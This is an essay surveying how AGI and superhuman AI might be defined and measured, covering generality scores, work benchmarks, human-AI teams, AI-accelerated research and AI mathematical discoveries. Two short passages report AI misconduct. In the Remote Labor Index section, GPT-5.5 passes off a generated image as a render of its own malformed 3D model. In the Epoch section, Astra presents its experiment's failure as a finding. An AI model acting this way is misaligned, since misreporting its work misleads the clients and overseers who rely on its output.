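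Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. For example, if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, no rule for guessing the next toss will be right more than half the time on average. But most of those sequences have no pattern. In a world with regularities, some methods can be better than others at nearly everything worth learning. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simple environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument against that measure, which is that no system with limited resources could do well in such a vast range of environments.

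They propose a different goal, *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which could learn to outperform people at anything people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and argue against using the same AI to fold proteins and laundry.

Specialised systems don't always outperform general ones, even at a single task. AlphaFold shows how well a specialised system can do, but in mathematics a general model has done better. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) recount in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that two specialised DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later, a version of Gemini, a general language model,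 scored 35 while working in ordinary language within the human time limit.

Their goal is also very broad for something they present as an alternative to generality, since it includes every task people can do. They leave open how to decide which other tasks are useful, so anyone comparing two such systems would have to make that decision, which again means choosing weights.

Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. Both sides accept that people can learn a wide range of things that matter to them, and that this range is a tiny part of what is logically possible. A machine could surpass people within the human range, outside it, or both. Calculators and chess programs already do well at tasks where people can barely compete.

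### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch goes further than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. If so, machines could never surpass people in kind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation that a machine can.
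2. Creating and criticising explanations is a form of computation.
3. Therefore people could, with enough time and memory, understand any explanation that a machine could.
4. Therefore a machine could surpass people only in speed and memory.

Deutsch adds that people can already increase their speed and memory by using computers, so a machine might not keep even those advantages. On this view there is only one threshold, between systems that can create explanations and systems that can't, and people have already crossed it. Bostrom's quality superintelligence, a mind that is vastly smarter than a human's and not just faster, therefore could not exist as a separate kind of mind.

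The weakest step in the argument is from carrying out a computation to understanding it. Someone with a pencil, a rule book and many thousands of lifetimes could work through every calculation behind AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol and still have no idea why the move was good. Similarly, a person's brain could run a superintelligent program without the person understanding anything the program had worked out.

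Deutsch has another argument that doesn't depend on this step. He says that if people couldn't understand some part of the world, there would have to be a boundary beyond which our explanations stop working, and that believing in such a boundary is no better than believing in the supernatural. But the boundary might be in us rather than in the world. Noam Chomsky points out that rats can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction. Prime numbers aren't supernatural, and the rat is presumably unaware that there is something it can't understand.

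Deutsch could answer that rats don't create explanations at all, so they are below the threshold and can't show that explainers have limits. This is fair, and nobody has produced an explanation that people demonstrably can't understand, though we would struggle to find one if it existed.

Even if Deutsch is right, a difference in speed can be so large that it hardly matters whether it is also a difference in kind. A machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person would finish in an hour what takes the person 114 years. People could eventually discover the same new drug as the machine, but too late for a patient who needs it this year.

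### Ten areas and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to score the generality of a real model. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts its tests from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading psychological theory of human abilities, which also guides most modern intelligence tests. A model can earn up to 10 points in each of ten areas, for a maximum score of 100.

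| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores form an *uneven profile*, often called jagged, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Many of the tests, such as recalling the plot of a film or saying which of two notes is higher, are easy for people. But a full score is hard to get, because hardly any well-educated adult is proficient in everything on the list.

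The totals also depend on the equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed and 0% on storing memories would still get 9 points towards AGI for its speed. He doubts that a system that can't remember anything new between sessions is generally intelligent.

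Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models, both now out of date. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked GPT-6 Astra against a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly tested it on some of the relevant abilities. The results OpenAI reported include 97.6% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath problems and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. These figures aren't on a common human scale, so they can't replace the ten-area total.

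### The average or the weakest area

A machine that scores 95 in three areas and 5 in a fourth has a higher average than one that scores 70 in all four (72.5 against 70). But if generality is measured by a system's weakest area, the first machine scores 5 and the second scores 70.

There are compromises between these extremes. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages,

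*M* = ( (1/*n*) × Σ *s*^*p* )^(1/*p*),

where *s* is the score in each of *n* areas and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more.

| Rule | 95, 95, 95, 5 | 70, 70, 70, 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 72.5 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (*p* → 0) | 45.5 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 17.3 | 70 |
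| Lowest score (*p* → −∞) | 5 | 70 |

Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. However, a single score of zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the size of that number affects the result. On Hendrycks and colleagues' figures, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 10% with a millionth of a percentage point in place of the zero, and about 39% with one percentage point.

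The right rule depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Excellent hearing doesn't make up for a driver's blindness, so the weakest ability sets the limit there, but a good notebook can make up for a research assistant's poor memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions", and say that using very long prompts in place of memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. This seems right for long tasks, but the results on ARC-AGI-3 show that notes can be enough for shorter ones.

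The case of Henry Molaison casts doubt on the strictest rule. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, though he could still improve at some physical skills with practice. He would have scored close to zero for storing memories. This was a severe handicap, and he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Yet he held conversations, solved crosswords and scored above average on an intelligence test, so it would be odd to say that he had no general intelligence.

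The lowest-score rule also depends on how finely the areas are divided. Splitting "vision" into twenty skills can lower a system's worst score but never raise it. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index with this feature. It takes a system's worst result within each family of tests and requires a minimum in every family. That is sensible for deciding whether a machine is safe to leave unsupervised, but with enough families, every person would score zero in at least one and fail.

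Some researchers look instead at tasks that people find easy. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. Such failures matter in practice because we take these abilities for granted. For example, an employer hiring someone to check contracts doesn't think to ask whether they would notice a missing page.

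Tasks that people find easy are a one-sided test of whether machines have surpassed people, because they cover only human strengths. A test made up of ten-digit multiplications would have the opposite bias, since most people would do badly on it and any calculator would do well. Easy tasks are a good way to find out whether a machine has matched the range of human abilities, but a machine could fail a few of them and still be better than people at most things.

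The list of weaknesses also changes quickly. In July 2026 Margondai and colleagues named the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as one of the more durable human advantages. By December a contest entry had scored over 91% on them. The human advantage in physical work has been more durable so far. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

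A machine that did at least as well as a particular person in every area, and better in some, would have surpassed that person under any of these rules. It still might not have surpassed humanity, since a specialist could beat it in each area.

### Whether human-level generality is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (Nature, February 2026), Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. They say general intelligence doesn't require being good at everything, since no person is, and doesn't require a body or a human way of thinking. They add that we judge other people to be intelligent from what they say and do in many different situations, and that language models now do well in a very wide range of them, from conversation to advanced mathematics.

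Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks general intelligence arrived even earlier. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports his explanation that predicting the next word requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains a much broader ability. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, and some who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division.

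His claim is mostly about breadth, and DeepMind's grid supports it on that point. In 2023 the grid placed ChatGPT in the general column, though at the lowest level of AI there. The argument in Nature is about reaching human *level*, so breadth alone is not enough to support it. Its weak point is the inference from scores to abilities, which is riskier for machines than for people. Success on many unrelated tests makes that inference safer but doesn't guarantee that the untested abilities are there.

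Some critics judge AI by a standard other than generality. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first promoted the idea of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet, which is a complaint about learning efficiency. Ben Goertzel, another early promoter, said that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A machine that could do everything Goertzel can would be at least as general as he is, so his remark counts more against Astra's superiority to humans than against its generality.

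Hassabis sets a much higher standard for AGI. In January 2026 he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). By October he expected AGI in two to three years. 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. If this includes the abilities of Mozart and Einstein, no individual has ever met the definition. Chen and his co-authors compare machines with one ordinary person, while Hassabis compares them with everything people have shown they can do, so they could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

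The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's scale, in which *minimal AGI* is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. *Full AGI* covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and great symphonies, and artificial superintelligence lies beyond that. Minimal AGI would match an ordinary person without necessarily surpassing anyone, but full AGI would surpass every individual in breadth even before reaching superintelligence, because nobody has ever been outstanding at everything people do.

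A model can have some of the abilities of full AGI before it reaches minimal AGI. AI models have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, but may still fail at something an eight-year-old finds easy. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, but the AGI Society noted that neither specified a definition or a test. Legg had been more cautious in December 2025, when he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI to follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder.

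## Superiority at paid work and at research

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". This definition weights abilities by the wages they earn, so no one has to decide how much hearing should count relative to mathematics.

Defining the milestone as outperforming people at most valuable work doesn't settle how to count "most". Suppose a town has 60 cleaners who earn £20,000 a year and 40 lawyers who earn £60,000. A machine that could do all the lawyers' work but none of the cleaners' would cover 40% of the jobs and 67% of the pay. The list of valuable work also changes once machines can do some of it. People used to earn a living by doing sums. Calculators now outperform them completely, but the price of a sum has fallen to almost nothing. Machines could take over one kind of work after another in this way and still not outperform people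 at most of the work that employers pay people to do.

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an *employment test*, which the AGI Society includes in its list of tests for general intelligence. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Doing work acceptably is easier than outperforming humans at it, but a whole job is harder than a single task because it includes finding out what needs doing. Nilsson also wanted general systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs, whereas the charter seems to allow a separate program for each.

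### Tests built from paid work

Nobody has tried machines in thousands of whole jobs, so researchers test them on samples of work. The best-known sample, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations that people do mainly on computers, from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. On 220 of these tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The blinding wasn't perfect, since answers from xAI's model Grok sometimes mentioned Grok by name.

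The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Because ties count, a model can score above 50% even if experts prefer the person's work more often. For example, a model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 25% and loses 45% scores 55%. But OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, so experts preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.4's in only 17% of comparisons. On these tasks, models have very probably overtaken professionals. EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

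AI has done much worse on freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, along with the original briefs and files. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and audio production, and took the professionals about 29 hours on average. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. Manus, the best of the first six AI agents tested, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Common problems were poor quality and incomplete work, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

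By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this improvement came from a better harness, with over 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 of 240 projects) and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50 projects). A second freelancer would presumably fail some of these comparisons too, so a machine could match people without reaching 100%, but 21% is probably still well short of human performance.

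The kind of work probably matters more than the length of the projects in explaining why models do so much better on GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing work that many professions share, such as writing and web search, while many freelance projects require someone to operate design software and check the result by eye or ear. Both tests supply a full brief, so vague instructions don't explain the gap. Length doesn't seem to explain it either, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer.

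In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of the model. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice the substitution. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges.

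OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on two more tests of work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, up from 53.6%. The announcement gives no human score for either test, so these results don't show whether Astra outperforms people.

Agents' Last Exam comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and has over 1,500 tasks from experts in 55 occupations. The College Fix reports that every model in the first results, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the exam's hardest level. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives Fable 5 a pass rate of 22.0%, while OpenAI's table gives it 48.7%, so the two figures must reflect different scoring rules or test conditions. Astra's 59.3% therefore probably doesn't mean that it completed that share of the tasks.

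Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose work for a test by its share of the economy, because the best models are too expensive for many ordinary tasks. Their test covers eleven fields where they expect those models to matter most, such as chip design and law. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but a machine could lead in all eleven fields without being able to do most paid work.

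### From tasks to jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to automate its own work in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch has for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, for example, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

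The researchers removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the average score down. However, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models met the standard for employees on the tasks that remained.

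Small failure rates add up over a long job. If a job has ten steps and a machine gets each right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them. Models can do this to some extent. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, its score on GDPval rose by five points.

Paid work also involves deciding what the task is. GDPval puts all the context in the prompt, and in its tests models did worse when they received less of it. An accountant might spend a morning finding out that two departments use the word "customer" differently before having a task that could appear in GDPval. The test also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people.

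*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) considers a definition that sets these difficulties aside: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets it, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. An AI could therefore meet this definition and still fail Nilsson's employment test for most jobs.

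### People and machines in teams

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that replacing people is the wrong target. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, so comparing a machine with a person when each works alone encourages them to build substitutes for workers. Substitutes can lower wages for the skills they replace, while machines that complement people's skills tend to make people more productive and can raise their pay. Tests of machines working alone also rarely reward asking a useful question, admitting doubt or helping a colleague learn.

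One proposal is to start with real software problems and compare four groups: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working together at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would record the number of problems solved and the time taken. They would also check whether people accepted the right suggestions, and whether people were better or worse at solving problems by themselves afterwards.

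In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams of people and AI also did better at creating things than at making decisions.

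As an AI improves, a person who checks its work can become less useful. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an AI's mistakes but also changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 70 of 100 cases right, the reviewer fixes 18 and spoils 7, which raises the total to 81. If the AI gets 90 right, the reviewer fixes 6 and spoils 9, which lowers the total to 87. With these error rates, the reviewer stops helping once the AI is right about 86% of the time.

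In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and programs, beating teams that included grandmasters. Programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse.

How people use AI also affects the results. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts wrote nearly as well as experts when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model did most of the writing, experts did worse, because they stayed too close to its version. In another study, people and AI together assessed medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. But a review of research on teams found that adding an AI member often reduced communication and trust.

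The main reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that a team's score can't show whether a machine has surpassed people, since some of the credit belongs to the person. They accept that tests of machines alone are useful for this, and want to add team tests to them. Benchmarks also probably have less influence than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A company that wants to cut its wage bill will pay for a machine that replaces workers, whatever the benchmarks reward.

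Team tests are particularly useful in research, where people still direct most of the work. In a small trial described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The newer model made its users about 1.8 times as fast at this one task, the kind of work that goes into building the next model.

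### Good's chain of improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that superiority at this kind of work would matter more than any other. Good called a machine *ultraintelligent* if it could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. With one unstated step filled in, the argument runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than people are.
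3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine could design a better one.
4. The new machine would be an even better designer, so it could design a better one still.
5. This would continue until machines had left human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

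The argument also applies to a machine that is better than people only at designing AI. Such a machine could start the same chain even if it couldn't do many everyday tasks.

The first premise leaves out much of the work. Designers also have to test their ideas, which may mean waiting for chips, electricity and long training runs. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days then takes 28, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 days would remain, which limits the speed-up to five times.

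The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. If every new machine adds half as much ability as the one before, the total gain never reaches twice the first gain. But if the improvements stay the same size and each takes half as long as the last, starting with one year, there is no limit to how many fit into two years. Neither outcome follows from Good's argument, so which one to expect depends on evidence about how better AI affects AI research.

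In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

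Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore not evidence that Claude had already outperformed Anthropic's researchers.

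OpenAI published more detailed figures that month in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so agents might do worse on the rest of the work. In September OpenAI had also said that its agents logged 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026). That ratio measures effort, and a day of an agent's effort may produce much less or much more than a day of a researcher's.

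Google DeepMind's reports are harder to interpret. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true if research is getting harder, since AI might then be helping a lot just to keep progress at its old pace. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing more recent work or using a looser standard.

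This evidence supports a weaker claim than Good's, that people can improve AI faster with AI's help. For Good's chain to start, a machine would have to do all of the work better than people, or at least well enough to continue without them. An agent that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks can't do that yet, though its success rate doubled in seven months.

### Discovery as a benchmark

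The comparison with people is clearer in mathematics, because a proof is either correct or incorrect and the human baseline for a famous open problem is everyone who has tried to solve it. AI surpassed people by this standard repeatedly in 2026.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with the model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. That conjecture concerns when a system of polynomial equations is reversible. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to check but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The complaint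 made about Deep Blue, that it won by raw speed, therefore doesn't seem to apply here.

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. One person would take about 440 years to work the same 880,000 hours, so the result is closer to what Bostrom called collective superintelligence than to the work of one brilliant mathematician.

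The AGI Society adds that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof. The proof is therefore evidence of what AI can do, but not evidence that Astra could have found it. Credit is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies seeing that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needed no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, so their proof is a success for people and machines working together.

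Later results were at least as surprising. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. As Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's article on the result.

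Other discoveries improve a known result without settling the question. For over a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to reduce it to 186. The goal is 2, so the problem remains unsolved, but the bound measures how far each result got.

Someone could still report only the successes. A list of solved problems doesn't show how many others the same systems attempted, or how many problems people solved that AI couldn't. A proper benchmark would fix a list of open problems in advance and record every attempt. Even so, solving one of these problems is a real achievement however many other attempts failed, unlike getting one multiple-choice question right by luck.

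### Solving problems and finding them

People had already stated all these problems and decided that they mattered. Erdős's conjecture gave the model something definite to prove or disprove, and mathematicians could tell when it had succeeded. Someone looking for a new question has no such test. There are endless true statements about numbers that nobody has bothered to prove, and most aren't worth proving.

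In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis had proposed a test of whether a machine can produce a new theory: train it only on what people knew in 1911, and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had worked out that gravity should bend light, but he predicted only about half the correct deflection for starlight passing the Sun. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. The machine would therefore have important clues, but not the idea that matter curves space and time.

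The test would be hard to run fairly. One later textbook in the training data could reveal the answer, and much less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a model, so a failure might show only that the machine had too little to learn from. The wording of the request would also matter, because asking the machine to reconcile gravity with special relativity would give it the problem that Einstein had to recognise as important. A stricter version would just ask what was wrong with the physics of 1911.

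Even a success would be a rediscovery of a theory the testers already knew. This makes the test easier to mark, but the testers could penalise a machine for finding a different theory that worked equally well. Several successes with different cutoff dates, such as deriving natural selection from what biologists knew before Darwin, would be much more convincing than one.

The planned ARC-AGI-4 is also supposed to test invention, so its designers will have to decide what counts as a good invention. If they accept only answers they have thought of themselves, they will be testing whether a machine can guess those answers. If they reward anything new, a machine could score well by producing nonsense. Requiring an invention to work, for example by making a task possible or shorter, would avoid both problems but exclude ideas whose use becomes clear only later.

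Solving problems and inventing theories overlap, because mathematicians have often had to invent new concepts to solve old problems. In the early 1800s Évariste Galois wanted to know which equations people could solve with ordinary algebra, and his answer helped create group theory, now a large part of mathematics. An AI-written proof could contain such an idea, but mathematicians might need years to find out how useful it is elsewhere.

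Hong and colleagues found that current models came up with promising research directions at Epoch but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A good researcher would have suspected the experiment first, so at least in this case, Astra had trouble criticising its ideas rather than coming up with them.

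## What makes a threshold a milestone

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, but its work falls short of freelancers' on about four projects in five, so it has passed people by only one of these standards. Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself make the threshold important, just as drivers ignore nearly every mile their odometer adds.

A threshold has a good claim to be a milestone if it passes four tests:

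1. People can tell when something has crossed it.
2. Something changes sharply there.
3. Important consequences follow.
4. Somebody should act differently because of it.

Many thresholds pass some of these tests and fail others.

| Threshold | Recognisable? | Sharp change? | Consequences? | Reason to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car reaches 100,000 miles | Yes | No | Hardly any | Hardly any |
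| A person turns 18 | Yes | No | Yes, by law | Yes |
| A recession begins | Often only months later | Not always | Yes | Yes, if anyone knew |
| A nuclear reaction becomes self-sustaining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A nuclear reactor's behavior changes sharply at a threshold, where a small difference in design makes an enormous difference to what happens. If each generation of neutrons is 1% smaller than the last, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to almost nothing after a thousand generations, but if each is 1% larger, they grow to about 21 million.

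The 18th birthday matters because legislators needed a line and chose one that anybody can check, not because people change abruptly that day. A recession, by contrast, has real effects but no visible starting point. In December 2008, the American economists who date recessions announced that one had begun a year earlier.

### The case against AGI as a milestone

In May 2025, soon after OpenAI released o3, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their site, AI Snake Oil, that AGI is not a milestone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

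1. No level of capability has special significance, so nobody will be able to tell when a company has built AGI.
2. AI affects the economy only as people adopt it, which takes decades.
3. An AI's power depends on what people allow it to do, so there is no level of capability at which people inevitably lose control.
4. A declaration of AGI therefore gives businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to change their plans.

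Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and the use of the bomb quickly affected a war and then world politics. They think people expect AGI to be similar, but that its arrival will be open to doubt and its effects will be slow.

The example given for the first premise is a hypothetical, much better version of o3 that can find any web page and run any code it needs. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine. It would meet some definitions of AGI, but it couldn't learn from experience without retraining and would probably fail at many real tasks.

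Narayanan and Kapoor also sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. Some definitions depend on an AI's effects, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to most economically valuable work. But those effects also depend on the world around the AI. If we refuse to let an AI run large medical experiments on people, it can't replace a medical researcher, however capable it is. Definitions based on an AI's inner workings are hard to test. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to raise scores without making the systems more useful. They conclude that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect, as economists do with recessions.

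The second premise relies on history. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread, because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even during the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged less than 3% a year. If adoption takes this long, a lead of a few months in building AGI would be worth little to the United States or China.

For the third premise, they criticise how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines "powerful AI". His definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if somebody gives it the means.

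### How the premises have held up

The first premise has held up well. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply in 2026, but success on freelance projects rose more gradually and is still low. Each test would therefore give a different date for when AI became generally capable. Something important may still have happened, just as a recession can put people out of work before anyone has dated it.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if other parts of the work had become the bottleneck. But the company changed how it writes code in a few years at most, not decades. AI companies are unusually well placed to use their own products, so a hospital or a tax office would probably take longer.

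Some delays in medicine don't depend on how clever the researchers are. *Why there is no AGI* draws on the physician Emilia Javorsky's argument that researchers have to show a cancer drug works in human patients, which takes as long as the patients' bodies take to respond. Even if a machine thought of a better drug in a second, the trial would still take time.

The best reply to the second premise is that earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it or teach the workers to use it. A machine that could do everything people do could take over much of that work, so history would be a less reliable guide to its adoption, although it still couldn't make a legislature vote faster or patients trust it sooner. The premise is therefore stronger if AGI means something like an improved o3 than if it means a machine that can do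 any job.

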